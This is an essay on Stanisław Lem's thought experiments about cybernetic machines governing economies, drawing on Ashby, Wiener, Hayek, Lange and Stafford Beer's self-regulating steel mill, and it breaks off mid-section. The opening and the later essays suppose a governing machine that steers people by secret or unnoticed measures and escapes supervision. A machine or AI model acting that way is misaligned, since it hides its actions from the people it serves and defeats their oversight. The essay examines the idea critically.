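# Government by self-regulating machine: Stanisław Lem's thought experiments on hidden social control

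## Homeostats and black boxes

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish writer known abroad mostly for the novel *Solaris*. In two books of long essays on technology, he worked through a thought experiment in which a society hands the regulation of its economy, or of its affairs in general, to a machine meant to keep certain quantities steady, such as employment or the standard of living. Lem thought that such a machine could end up steering people, without malice, by means that nobody had chosen. It could keep a measure secret because the measure would fail if people heard of it, or it could use a measure whose effect nobody recognises, including the machine itself. He concluded that people should go on making the decisions themselves.

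The earlier book is *Dialogues*, eight conversations between a naive enthusiast, Hylas, and a sage, Philonous, both named after characters in George Berkeley. *Between an Animal and a Machine*, Majewski's (2018) study of Lem's essays, dates the writing to 1954–1956, the first edition, published in Kraków, to 1957, and the second, with two annexes, to 1972. (Penguin Random House's notice for the English edition of *Dialogues* dates the later essays to 1971.) The full Polish title lists fifteen subjects, starting with atomic resurrection and ending with machines for governing and the design of social systems. In 1955, while Lem was writing the book, a dictionary of philosophy published in Warsaw still called cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". Majewski found only a handful of reviews, none of which gave the book's argument much attention. *Dialogues* did not appear in English until Peter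 Butko's translation, which NetGalley (2021), a site for advance review copies, lists for September 2021.

Lem returned to the question in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), whose title plays on Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*. Joanna Zylinska's English translation appeared in 2013. Lem devotes a section of one chapter to the governing machine, after sections on how anyone could build a device cleverer than its builder and on what it means to rely on a device that nobody understands.

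Both books draw on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Lem, then a young physician, read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in English with a dictionary and learned much of the language that way.

A household thermostat illustrates most of the ideas Lem took over. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, and a switch turns the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. The heater changes the temperature, which in turn controls the heater. This loop is called feedback, and it is negative because each correction opposes the deviation that triggered it. If the reading arrives late, the temperature overshoots and oscillates, a fault that matters a good deal in *Dialogues*. The thermostat is a regulator, which means it acts on a system to keep a chosen quantity within set limits. If the water pipes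 will burst below freezing, temperature is also an essential variable, a quantity that must stay within limits for the system to survive or count as stable. The room is in equilibrium when small disturbances, such as an open door, die away instead of growing.

A thermostat cannot recover from bad wiring. If someone connects its switch the wrong way round, it will heat a warm room until the fuel runs out.

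### Ashby's homeostat

In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) built a machine he called the homeostat, which could recover from bad wiring. Time magazine's *The Thinking Machine*, reported from his laboratory in a mental hospital near Gloucester, compared it to four storage batteries set in a square, with a small magnet swinging over each.

The homeostat has to keep each magnet's angle from its central position within bounds. When a magnet leans, its unit sends a current proportional to the lean to the other three units. In each of them, the current passes through components that set its direction and strength, then through a coil that pushes that unit's magnet. Each magnet therefore pushes the other three, and their movements push it in turn. The settings of those components determine whether the magnets settle. With some settings, all four go to the centre and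 return there when an experimenter moves one aside. With others, each push comes back stronger, and the magnets swing away faster and faster.

Ashby then added a relay and a stepping switch to each unit. When the magnet leans by more than about 45 degrees, the relay closes and the switch moves to its next position, which changes the settings for the incoming currents. The switch keeps stepping at regular intervals until the magnet is back within the limit, when the relay opens and the switch stays where it is. No part of the apparatus calculates which setting would help. Ashby took the values for the switch positions from a published table of random numbers, so the order of the trials is unrelated to the problem they are meant to correct.

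Each of the four switches has 25 positions, which gives 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 joint settings, the figure Ashby stated. If a share *p* of the settings is stable and every trial is an independent draw (a simplification, since a unit steps only when its own magnet is out), the chance that the first stable setting turns up on trial *k* is (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1) × *p*, and the average of *k* is 1/*p*. The search therefore takes two trials on average if half the settings are stable, and a hundred if one in a hundred is. If only one of the 390,625 settings works, the average is 390,625 trials, or about half that, 195,313, for a search that never repeats a setting.

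In the runs that Ashby recorded, the search was short. With one unit feeding back into itself, he reversed a connection, and the first new switch position restored stability. When he reversed it again, three positions failed before the fourth worked. But larger systems can take far more trials. If stability needs all *n* parts to be right at the same moment, and each has an even chance, then the probability of success on each trial, *p*, is 1/2^*n*. That means an average of sixteen trials for four parts and more than a million for twenty. Blind search could not regulate an economy unless the parts could settle separately or the regulator could learn from its failures. People would also have to live through a period of instability with each failed trial.

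Ashby called a system ultrastable if it keeps changing its own settings until its essential variables return within their limits. He contrasted this with an ordinary automatic pilot, which would increase every roll until the aircraft was lost if it were connected to the ailerons in reverse. A homeostat connected the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would push it past its limit, and it would then keep changing its connections until one of them levelled the wings. Because an ultrastable system finds working settings by trial, its designer can know much less. Ashby estimated that stabilising an ordinary system of a thousand variables requires adjusting at least a thousand quantities correctly, while an ultrastable one needs about six specifications.

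One of Ashby's tests of the homeostat bears directly on Lem's later worries. Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they could only move together. The system became unstable, and its switches stepped until it reached a new stable setting. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new setting had come to depend on it. Nobody had designed that dependence or could have found it by reading the wiring diagram, which didn't include the fibre.

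Lem uses the word homeostat for any regulator that restores its own equilibrium after a disturbance, including the self-regulating steel mill that the management theorist Stafford Beer proposed.

### How many responses a regulator needs

The homeostat shows how a regulator can find a good response without anyone choosing it. Ashby's law of requisite variety, a theorem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), addresses how many responses the regulator needs.

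Ashby set it up as a game on a rectangular table. A disturbance picks a row, the regulator sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Assume that no outcome occurs twice in the same column, so that one fixed response to different disturbances always gives different results. The regulator wants as few distinct outcomes as possible, ideally one. To hold the outcome constant it has to change columns every time the row changes. With three columns it can do this for three rows at best, and at the fourth it must reuse a column and let a new outcome in. In general, with *r* possible disturbances and *c* possible responses, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *r*/*c*. Nine disturbances against three responses leave at least three outcomes, however clever the play. Measured in logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

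variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Ashby summarized his theorem as "only variety can destroy variety". For example, if a press photographer must photograph twenty subjects that differ in light and distance, the camera needs at least twenty settings for all the negatives to match. Ashby also wrote that Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly called total, had only one man's capacity as a regulator. No invention can overturn the theorem, because it concerns which arrangements of a table are possible and does not depend on experiment.

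Lem writes that "only a very complex regulator will cope with a very complex system", but he doesn't derive the claim. Ashby's law supplies most of a derivation, and Lem very likely knew it, since Majewski reports that *Dialogues* rests largely on Wiener and Ashby. A national economy can go wrong in many ways that call for different remedies. A regulator with few remedies will leave many of the bad outcomes uncorrected, and if a single dictator has too few, any simple device that replaces him will too.

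Ashby's law gives Lem only limited support, because it concerns the number of responses a regulator has, not its internal workings. A book of instructions with one entry for each disturbance would have enough variety, and anybody could read it. Lem needs the further premise that nobody could write such a book for a society in advance to conclude that nobody would understand the regulator's workings. The variety needed also depends on how much the surroundings absorb unaided. Ashby proved a more general version of the law in which each outcome may occur *k* times in a column, and the lower limit then drops by log *k*. Households that save for bad years and firms that find new suppliers absorb some disturbances themselves, so the ruler of a partly self-regulating society needs less variety. Even a regulator with enough variety may fail by choosing the wrong response to a disturbance.

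Ashby later went further. According to the Cybernetics Society, he and Roger Conant published a theorem in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem came too late for Lem to use, but it similarly suggests that whatever regulates a society well must contain some counterpart of that society.

### Building what nobody can design

Lem approaches the question of who could build such a machine through another of Ashby's ideas, the intelligence amplifier, which would multiply a person's intelligence as an excavator multiplies its driver's strength. If the factor were about a hundred, as it is for many industrial machines, an average person would command an intelligence quotient of 10,000. The number is only a figure of speech, since the tests rank people against other people and the highest scores Lem mentions are around 190. The difficulty is that a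 constructor who writes the machine's plan of action thereby fixes the limits of its intelligence, so how can it be cleverer than he is? Ashby had posed a version of this question in the title of a 1952 paper listed in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?"

Lem's solution is to give up the plan. Engineers could instead treat the amplifier as a black box, a device they know only by which inputs give which outputs. Lem uses the term in a stronger sense, in which nobody knows the inner workings of the box, including its designer. He sees this as the last stage of a long process. People once understood their hammers and bows completely. In an industrial society no one understands every device, but someone understands each one, so society as a whole still has the knowledge, which it loses with the black box.

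To make the idea less absurd, Lem describes an aquarium. When a little powdered iron is added to a tank of ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, they swallow some of it with their food. A magnet outside the tank then influences how they move. The field's strength is the input and the colony's movement is the output, so the experimenter has a working system made of parts whose construction he could not diagram. Lem says that someone has done this, but the claim rests on his word. He admits that nobody had a use for the result, that such trials had led to no breakthrough, and that many cyberneticists disliked the approach.

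Lem's better example is a man who wants to cross a ditch. A conventional engineer would refuse to jump until he had measured gravity and the strength of his muscles and worked out the mechanics of the leap. Lem's unorthodox technologist just jumps, and if he lands on the far side, the problem is solved. In some sense his nervous system has done the necessary mathematics. He cannot write it down, because that would mean translating wordless processes in his nerves and muscles into symbols, and the parts of the brain that handle symbols are not the parts that direct the jump. Lem wants the amplifier to work the same way, turning inputs into solutions without formulating anything in between.

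Lem then makes a stronger claim, that a black box of this order *has* no algorithm. He uses "algorithm" to mean a ready-made program that predicts every stage, which he concedes is a slightly unconventional use of the word in engineering. A bridge designer has an algorithm in this sense, even if the bridge may fall under a load he left out of his calculations. Lem argues that brains and societies have none, because an algorithm must be repeatable and a society may act differently when the same situation recurs.

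This argument is too hasty. Ashby had already explained how a fully determinate machine can look spontaneous. If someone pushes a magnet of the homeostat on Monday and again on Tuesday, the response may differ because the switches have moved in between. An observer who watches only the magnets will find no cause for the change, but one who also watches the switches will find that the same complete state always leads to the same next state. Societies also have internal states that change, if only because people remember what happened last time. So the failure to repeat shows that the outward situation alone is not enough to predict the response, not that there is no rule. Lem elsewhere calls the behaviour of his machine probabilistic, and chance would break the repetition, but somebody could still write down a probabilistic rule. In practice, though, nobody will ever have a full list of the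 internal states of a society, or of a regulator complex enough to manage one, and for government this limit may be what matters.

### Unknown, unknowable, unnecessary

Lem says variously that nobody knows how a black box works, that nobody could know, and that nobody needs to know, and he does not distinguish these claims. At one point he writes that the designer will not know the mathematical function linking inputs to outputs, mainly because the designer does not need it, and that finding it is not necessarily impossible. A little later he says that it is impossible to know this for very complex systems. When he puts a machine in charge of an economy, he writes that no one knows or can know its algorithm.

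The jumper and the ciliates support the modest claim that the workings of a black box are unknown. This claim describes what is known at a given time, which research may change. Lem himself says only that we do not yet know exactly how the brain works.

The nearest thing to an argument that they are unknowable is again in Ashby. The black-box chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* shows that inputs and outputs fix a mechanism only "up to an isomorphism", so they reveal its pattern of behaviour but not its construction. One of his examples pairs a heavy wheel, driven through a spring and turning in a trough of liquid, with an electrical circuit. With matching values the two give the same output for every input, and if someone covers the middle of each, no series of tests can tell them apart. But this limit applies to an observer who may not lift the cover, and engineers usually may. Even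 with the cover on, Ashby's experimenter can learn by testing what the box will do next, which is what citizens would most want to know. A governing machine is harder to test because the tests are few, the machine changes as it learns, and nobody can put a society back to its starting point and try again. These difficulties make the workings very hard to know, which is a good reason for caution, but they do not show that no one can know them.

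Whether anyone needs to know a machine's workings depends on its purpose. The jumper can do without theory because he sees the result at once, wants nothing else from the jump, and is the one who gets wet if he falls short. A regulator of a society produces many kinds of results, and its owners see only the few they have chosen to measure. Lem's enthusiasm for engineering conflicts with his political warning here, because if only results mattered there would be nothing to warn about. He partly recognizes this in a remark on the brain, which works without showing its owner how. He says evolution left out this knowledge because it had no use for survival, not to hide it from us, and that if we have a use for it we must get it ourselves. Likewise, the owners of a machine that has held employment steady for ten years have the result they asked for, but they would have to look at its workings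 to find out what else it did to get that result.

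## Society as a feedback system in Lem's Dialogues

Lem first applied these ideas to society in the last two conversations of *Dialogues*. In Dialogue VII he asks why economies swing between glut and shortage, and in Dialogue VIII he asks what happens to people when a government suppresses the swings. The governing machine comes up in only one exchange. The rest concerns societies that regulate themselves badly without one, and the problems that might make people want it.

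Philonous, the wiser of the two speakers, begins Dialogue VII by claiming that a society is more like an electronic brain than a living organism. A computer can finish one task, forget it and start another. A living brain cannot shed its past this way, and an organism cannot rearrange its organs. The parts of a society are more loosely connected, so people can reorganise themselves. Hylas does not see the likeness, and Philonous concedes that he has overstated it. The comparison weakens further when he later explains social change by what people remember. His argument requires only that a society consist of elements that act on one another through feedback. Because each element is a human brain, a complete model is hopeless, so he proposes to work with averages, as an astronomer works with a planet's mass and ignores its atoms.

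### Delay and the business cycle

Philonous argues mainly from the delay between a disturbance and the response to it. He describes an aircraft whose autopilot corrects for wind, always a moment late. In a steady wind the delay does little harm. But if the wind comes in regular gusts and the delay is half their period, he says, each correction arrives when the aircraft is already swinging the other way, and pushes it further. A regular wave delayed by half a period is the same wave upside down, so the correction adds to the deviation it should cancel. The swings continue if the correction is as large as the deviation, and grow if it is larger.

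Delay can cause swings even without gusts. Let *x*(*t*) be the surplus of coal in week *t*, compared with the planned stock, and suppose that a regulator removes 1.2 times the surplus in its latest report. If the report is up to date, then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − 1.2*x*(*t*)

and a surplus of 1 becomes −0.2 and then 0.04. The regulator overshoots slightly each time, but the disturbance dies out. If the report is a week old, the rule becomes

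*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − 1.2*x*(*t* − 1)

After two weeks with a surplus of 1, the stock goes to −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52 and 1.91. When the stock is already short by 0.2, the latest report still shows a surplus of 1, so the regulator removes another 1.2. The swings grow, with successive extremes of −1.4, 1.91, −2.55 and 3.33, although the regulator has the same aim and strength as before.

Delay alone does not produce this. If the regulator uses week-old reports but removes only half the reported surplus, the stock goes 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 and settles. A regulator that removes *k* times the reported deviation brings the system to rest if *k* is below 2 with current figures, below 1 with figures one week old, below about 0.62 at two weeks and below about 0.15 at ten. A regulator with delayed figures can therefore keep a system stable, but only by removing just part of each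 reported deviation, which a government facing a shortage will rarely want to do.

Feedback is delayed by about a thousandth of a second in an electronic network, a tenth of a second in a nervous system, and months or years in an economy. Philonous uses the economy's long delay to explain boom and slump under capitalism. Producers see a profit and supply more, and when the market absorbs it, they increase supply again. By the time all the extra goods arrive, supply exceeds demand. Producers then dismiss workers, who can no longer buy the goods, and demand falls further. Hylas asks whether crises are the epilepsy of capitalism, and Philonous agrees with reservations. Majewski points out that Lem gives this metaphor to Hylas, the naive speaker, so the reader need not take it very seriously.

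Philonous credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with having changed the feedback without knowing any cybernetics. Investment depends on expected profit, expected profit on the state of the market, and the market on investment. A government can control investment most easily, so it can damp the swing by placing large orders when purchasing power falls. Philonous thinks this only delays the crisis. He expects automation to bring capitalism to a critical point within twenty years, since workers who have lost their jobs to machines cannot buy what the machines make. Capitalism survived the mid-1970s, when the twenty years ended.

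### Holding an unstable society together by force

Animal populations also oscillate. When predators multiply, they eat too much of their prey and then starve, which lets the prey recover. According to Philonous, animal populations last only if they reach a balance of their own, but a government can hold an unbalanced society steady by force. He compares this to a machine that uses some of its energy to damp its own vibration, which leaves less for work. In a society, the energy is people's labour, which goes into supervision and policing. The disturbance remains, and he thinks this is why social systems, unlike species, have so often changed through violent revolts.

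The contrast is less sharp than Lem makes it. In the simplest equations for predators and prey, which the mathematician Vito Volterra studied, the two populations cycle forever without settling. Gamekeepers also hold animal numbers down by force every season. Societies differ in that the people who apply the force belong to the system they are trying to steady, and their responses to its swings can start new ones.

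In Dialogue VIII Philonous says that whatever a government achieves by repression and prohibition serves to turn a nonlinear system into a linear one by reducing the degrees of freedom of its members. A degree of freedom is an independent way in which something can vary. A train on a track has one and a ship at sea has two, and Lem extends the term to the range of actions open to a person. He uses "linear" more loosely. Mathematicians call a system linear if effects are proportional to causes and the effects of separate causes add up. Lem starts from proportionality but also uses the word for systems whose laws stay the same over time, which is a different property. For example, he gives Volterra's equations as a linear case. Their laws are fixed, but they are nonlinear because they multiply the number of predators by the number of prey. Lem's claim about repression makes best sense if "linear"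 means predictable.

Read this way, the claim follows from counting. If ten people can each choose among four actions, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible combinations. If a government forbids two of the four, 2^10 = 1,024 are left. A government that cannot increase its own variety to meet Ashby's law may reduce everyone else's instead. But the forbidden actions include ways people would have corrected disturbances themselves, such as finding another supplier or telling a minister that he is wrong. Repression therefore makes the society easier to predict but leaves more of the regulating to the centre. Philonous emphasises the loss of discoveries and works of art. A plan meant to foresee everything has no place for them, since nobody can foresee an original idea.

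He also says that a society can run smoothly without being happy, and cites experiments on group problem-solving that Alex Bavelas published in 1951. Bavelas found no positive correlation between how fast a group worked and how content its members felt. Philonous's other illustration is a chart with freedom on one axis and "mental temperature", the readiness to act against the rules, on the other. Tyranny and anarchy each have a region where only they can exist, but democracy has no such region and can always slide into one or the other. He plots no data, and he says the chart cannot predict anything because it leaves out history. Past conditions can continue to shape behavior, as when an animal that has spent its life in a cage keeps pacing the same few steps after someone opens the door.

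### The overloaded centre

The critique of central planning takes up much of Dialogue VII. Some critics have read the six earlier conversations as a smokescreen for it, but Majewski finds this hard to believe because the book is so long. Lem names no country, person or event. Majewski thinks this is partly because Lem feared the censor, but mostly because such abstract statements are hard to turn into particulars.

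Under capitalism, Philonous says, the loops between supply and demand are short and do not pass through the government. A shopkeeper who runs out of shoes orders more because he wants the profit. In a centrally planned economy, the same signal has to travel to the centre, and an order has to travel back. A worker who makes one small part of a product cannot see what his effort adds to the total, so he has little reason of his own to respond to a shortage. Decisions also tend to move upward, as officials pass reports up the hierarchy and lose the habit of deciding. More and more loops pass through a small ruling group, until they carry more information than it can process. The rulers enlarge the central administration, but the new offices lengthen the path each signal has to take.

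Philonous compares the result to a body without reflexes, which would have to attend consciously to its heartbeat, breathing and blood chemistry and could do nothing else. The coal example gives a rough idea of the problem. If a report goes up through five offices, an order comes down through the same five, and each office takes a week each way, the order arrives ten weeks after the event. With that delay, the planner can safely correct only about 15% of the reported deviation each week, because a stronger response makes the swings grow.

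A socialist producer is responsible for fulfilling the plan, which may not be what people want. When output falls short, the government intervenes late and treats the symptoms. Philonous describes a man running a steam engine without a governor, the device that adjusts the steam to the engine's speed. As the engine races, he insists that all is well. Then he braces the shaking building with iron rails, and finally he cuts the steam so much that the engine runs too slowly and he has to open the valve again. Philonous says governments similarly tighten and relax their political line at regular intervals, and officials blame each phase on someone's dogmatism or weakness.

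Lem's account shows how such a system could oscillate, but not that Poland's shortages arose this way. Showing that would have required measuring the delays and the strength of the responses. Majewski similarly criticizes the whole approach, writing that cybernetics described reality without explaining it.

### Hayek's dispersed knowledge and Lange's computer

Friedrich Hayek had already argued against central planning in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), but from a different starting point. Much of the knowledge an economy uses, he wrote, concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. No one person has all of this knowledge, and much of it is lost when it is converted into statistics. Prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know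 whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek and Lem both want decisions made close to the events, but they disagree about what stops the centre from making them. Lem's planner could in principle have the facts, but there are too many of them and they arrive too late, whereas Hayek's planner never gets some of them. Hayek treats prices as a means of coordination, while Lem thinks that the market's short feedback loops, each sensible for the producer concerned, add up to booms and slumps. Philonous wants to combine public ownership with what he calls social automatism, in which people's own interests lead them to do what society needs without orders from above, but he gives no design for it.

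The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Hayek in "The Computer and the Market", published posthumously in 1967. Critics of socialism had objected that a planning board would have to solve an enormous number of simultaneous equations. Lange replied that an electronic computer could solve them in less than a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device that was liable to oscillate, but he conceded that computers had limited capacity and that the market would still have some uses.

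Lange's reply is stronger against Lem than against Hayek because it concerns speed and capacity, but it addresses only part of the delay. Even if the central calculation takes a second instead of a week, reports still have to pass up through the offices, a delay that the designers of Chile's Project Cybersyn later tried to shorten. A faster computer also cannot correct false figures. Philonous says that the authorities let through only information that agrees with their plan, and a manager whose job depends on fulfilling the plan has a motive to report that he has done so.

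### Secrecy and custom without a machine

Philonous uses the story of a seasick passenger to explain how repression affects information. The captain announces that seasickness carries the death penalty. The passenger may keep himself from vomiting by a great effort of will, and the captain then sees a healthy man, although the ship is still rolling. As the sea gets rougher, even the fear of death stops working, and the captain can only keep the passenger quiet.

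A government goes through the same stages. It first uses force against opponents of the new system. When the swings grow, it turns the police and courts it already has on its own supporters. Eventually its measures contradict the promised freedom so plainly that it can no longer publish them, so it issues secret decrees, breaks its own laws and extends state secrecy over more and more of life. In Philonous's view, each step follows from the one before rather than from a despot's whim, because a government that will not change the structure of the system can damp the swings only by force.

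Lem thinks the greatest danger may be a society whose customs in schools, families and the arts make everyone think and act alike, until it resembles an anthill. Such a society could be stable and productive and share its goods fairly. Its members would find the harm hard to recognise, because nobody could point to any coercion.

By 1957 Lem had described both a secret that rulers keep on purpose and an effect that nobody notices. Both occur in human societies, and he had not yet connected either with a machine.

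### What Dialogue VII says about governing machines

Shortly after the anthill, Hylas mentions that he has read somewhere about a governing machine, an electronic network that would steer all social processes as the supreme authority. Philonous replies briefly that the idea comes from some cyberneticists and is purely theoretical. He says that people under capitalism compete more than they cooperate, so their life resembles the games that the mathematician John von Neumann analysed, with the winners becoming rich and the losers poor. He admits that this is an enormous simplification. The machine would be one of the players, but the only one with information about every move and all the parameters of the game. It could therefore work out the most probable next state and make moves that the others would have to follow or lose.

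Philonous remarks that such a machine would work by economic compulsion, as capitalism does, and that this is no accident. Some people therefore expect it to rescue capitalism where bourgeois economists cannot. Others see an "electronic Antichrist" that would standardise all social processes and achieve "statistical happiness" at the expense of individuality. Philonous allows that someone may build the machine one day, but he sees no more reason to want it than to want a machine for psychological torture, which could also be built. He thinks people need a better social system rather than an electronic ruler.

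The machine in this speech wins because it has more information than the other players, and it pressures them through the ordinary threat of ruin. It conceals nothing and is not a black box. Lem's case against machine rule in *Summa Technologiae* is therefore largely new. In the *Dialogues* he rejects the machine because nobody needs it, an argument that would fail against anyone who thought a better system required one.

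Philonous's own ideal is open to some of the same suspicion. In Dialogue VIII he wants to protect the best social structure from collapse, and he says that once builders can rely on a scientific theory, party politics will have no more place in society than in the construction of a nuclear reactor. Hylas objects that this hardly differs from what a tyrant does. Philonous calls the objection methodological nonsense and answers that social automatism will protect the structure without force. Hylas gives way. But people have lost a good deal of control over their lives if their circumstances lead them to keep a structure in place and they have no politics through which to change it, even if nobody forces them. Lem leaves Hylas uneasy and has him quote the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who would rather act stupidly on purpose than become a piano key.

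### Did Lem take the machine from Dubarle?

The phrase "machine à gouverner" comes from Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, who reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948. Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Lem names neither man in the exchange about the machine.

The resemblance is still close. Dubarle also started from von Neumann's games. In Wiener's English version, the machine makes the state the "best-informed player", which can offer everyone else the choice between "immediate ruin" and "planned co-operation". Dubarle feared a world in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" would depend on injustice. Lem puts "statistical happiness" in quotation marks and attributes the thought to other people. Any reader of von Neumann could have thought of the game and the well-informed player, but the phrase is so odd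 that coincidence is unlikely. Majewski suggests, on other grounds, that a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* may have inspired the first two conversations.

Lem therefore probably drew on Dubarle, and probably through Wiener. The evidence is circumstantial, since Lem did not acknowledge either source and could have found the phrase in another author's work. Wiener commented on the review that such machines were less dangerous in themselves than as tools some people could use to control the rest. Lem did not take up this point in Dialogue VII.

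### The second edition

Lem left the eight conversations as they were and added his criticism in essays. In his preface, which Penguin Random House quotes, he recalled "the almost limitless cognitive optimism" that cybernetics had given him. Majewski reports that Lem said in a later interview that the book showed "an excessive hope and faith in cybernetics". In the conversations, Philonous admits that cybernetic sociology, the study of societies with feedback models, has only a few beginnings. He expects it to develop as information theory matures, but it never did. Majewski adds that the book's visions of the future did not come true at all.

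In the first new essay, on lost illusions, Lem explains why information theory had disappointed him. Engineers could measure the information in a message, but biologists who tried to measure it in a cell or an embryo got widely different results. If nobody could reliably measure the information in a cell, Philonous's hope of a mathematics for whole societies was premature.

Lem also returns to rule by computers, which he thinks could come about in two ways. People could deliberately build a governing machine, and the social and ethical problem would be obvious because they made the decision themselves. Or computers and memory banks could grow together into national and then planetary networks without anyone intending them to govern, and the combined system of people and machines might begin to drift in a direction nobody wanted. Lem considers the second way more dangerous. Someone who seizes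 power knows what he is doing, and others may see through his plan, but a drift has no plan to discover, and the system's size and complexity hide its causes even when nobody means harm.

Lem doubts that supervision could solve this, because he holds that no system can fully describe or control itself. A second system could monitor the first, but it would need a third to monitor it, and so on without end. His doubt goes further than this premise allows. A regulator that cannot describe a society completely may still detect that rents have doubled or that people have stopped voting, and that may be enough to stop a harmful drift. The premise does imply that any given set of instruments will miss some drifts, and that nobody will know in advance which ones.

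The second essay extends the critique of planning into what Lem calls the pathology of governing. He rejects the belief that a handbook on the subject would be a weapon against socialism, since by the same logic a handbook of clinical pathology would be an attack on healthy people. A damaged regulator often keeps working. For example, a child with poor eyesight leans over to see the blackboard, but the posture strains the back and worsens the eyesight, so the child leans further. Lem also argues that a system with a memory gets used to intervention, as a patient gets used to sleeping pills. If two parties alternate in power and rewrite the law on the death penalty eight times in two years, people stop trusting the legislature, however good each version may be.

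He then turns to the informal circuits of managers, in a passage that Majewski quotes at length. The centre sets a plan that is physically impossible to carry out in full, so the managers have to decide which parts to fulfil. Lem denies that their private arrangements save the plan from random cuts, because people never cut at random. Managers who are partners on paper compete for the same materials, as they would in a market, but here the competition is illegal, and personal connections determine who gets what. The central authority has set these circuits going without knowing it, and the more that is decided through them, the less it can see of the economy. Each manager knows about his own bargains, but no one has drawn up or even seen the plan that the country actually carries out.

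## A factory that regulates itself, and who sets its values

In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem discusses a single firm before a whole economy. In the section "The Morality of Homeostats", he asks how a self-regulating factory would treat the people around it and who would decide its purpose.

Lem begins by comparing morality to geometry. Geometers can accept or reject the axiom that only one parallel to a line passes through a point outside it, and rejecting it gives a different geometry. Lem thinks moral systems also follow from adopted axioms, which differ between periods. His harshest example is a society that kills disabled newborns on principle. When we condemn it, he says, we judge one moral system from the standpoint of another. The comparison leaves out that, unlike two geometries, two moralities in one town often cannot coexist without someone getting hurt. But his argument about factories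 requires only that somebody give a regulator its aims, since data on ore prices cannot establish whether a worker's job matters.

### Beer's steel mill

The self-regulating factory was Stafford Beer's idea. Beer was English, though Lem calls him an American, and from 1956 to 1961 he headed a research group of more than seventy scientific staff at United Steel in Sheffield. Andrew Pickering's history of British cybernetics, *The Cybernetic Brain*, quotes Beer's papers from these years at length.

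In *Cybernetics and Management* (1959), Beer called only three of his examples "exceedingly complex": the economy, the brain and the company. He thought nobody would ever describe such systems fully. A company therefore had to survive changes its managers could not predict, and Beer wanted to give it a brain so that it could. At a symposium in Illinois in 1960, he compared the automatic factory that engineers were then planning to a dog whose spinal cord had been surgically cut off from its higher brain. Like the dog, the factory would have reflexes but couldn't adapt, so a radical change in the market would destroy it.

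Beer's design had three parts. A "T-machine" would take in figures on the factory and its surroundings, such as stocks, orders and finance, and find patterns in them. A "V-machine" would turn patterns into instructions, for example to order ore or change production. The "U-machine", an ultrastable device like Ashby's homeostat, would sit between them and search for an arrangement between the firm and its market that kept both stable.

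Beer tried out part of the plan at the Templeborough Rolling Mills, which made steel rods. His team picked nineteen quantities, from tons bought to tons requested, and combined them into twelve measures based on the ratio of expected to actual performance. They plotted these daily on boards in an operations room. Because no formula could capture the whole mill, Beer attached a correction factor to each forecast and adjusted it according to the forecast's past errors. The factor made up for whatever the analysts had overlooked, without identifying it. But his staff only simulated the T-machine, and the mill's human managers stood in for the U-machine. Beer later recalled in *Viable System Model* that people found the mathematics difficult, and that he eventually replaced it with terms from neurophysiology.

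Beer experimented with living material for the U-machine. He put iron filings into a tank of *Daphnia*, small freshwater crustaceans, which swallowed enough of them to respond to a magnet. Any order that began to form in the colony soon collapsed, apparently because tiny magnets were building up in the water. Lem's aquarium of iron-fed ciliates is so similar that he may have had a report of this experiment in mind. If so, the experiment is weak support for Lem's black boxes, because Beer never got the colony to regulate anything. Beer next tried light-sensitive protozoa and then a tank of pond water, but in 1962 he still had no U-machine, and the factory Lem was discussing had never run without its managers.

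### Output, profit or survival

According to Lem, some experts complained that Beer's mill lacked "religion". Beer had modelled it on a living organism, and an organism's only criterion of value is its own survival, at any cost to others. Biologists don't call a hungry predator wicked. Lem therefore asks whether the mill may devour its competitors if it has to. It would certainly do so if that were the way to survive, since nothing in the criterion protects a rival. The criterion can't settle whether it has the right. (Survival is here an aim that the designers install, and Lem doesn't argue that a machine with some other aim would come to seek it as a means.)

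He next asks whether the mill should maximise production or profit. A small example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the mill can sell *q* units of steel a week at a price of 100 − *q* each, that each unit costs 20 to make, and that fixed costs are 1,200. The weekly profit is then

*q*(100 − *q*) − 20*q* − 1,200 = 80*q* − *q*² − 1,200

The mill breaks even at 20 units and at 60, and its profit peaks at 400 when it makes 40. If its owners want the most profit, it should make 40 units. If they want as much steel as possible without a loss, it should make 60, which might mean 50% more jobs. If they only want the mill to survive, any output from 20 to 60 will do. An ultrastable machine that tried settings at random would stop at the first one in that range, so the size of the workforce would depend on the order of the machine's switch positions.

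*The Cybernetic Brain* reports that Beer never got as far as defining the U-machine's essential variable, so Lem was asking about a real gap in the design.

Lem finally asks what the mill should do if new technology makes steel unnecessary. Its built-in tendency to survive might lead it to reorganise itself to make plastic. Lem asks why it should choose plastic, and whether it would base the choice on usefulness to society or on profit. Comparing the mill to an organism doesn't help, because it is unclear what would have to survive. If the mill sells its furnaces, dismisses everyone and buys a plastics plant, the company survives, but the workers lose their jobs as they would if it had closed.

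### The board above the machine

According to Lem, Beer answered that a board of private owners sits above the mill's brain, making the most general decisions, which the brain carries out in the best way. This fits Beer's 1960 paper, in which he hoped that automation would free managers for "tasks of eugenics", meaning that they would speed up or slow down the growth of firms and decide which kinds should exist at all. The board would presumably decide on the move from steel to plastic.

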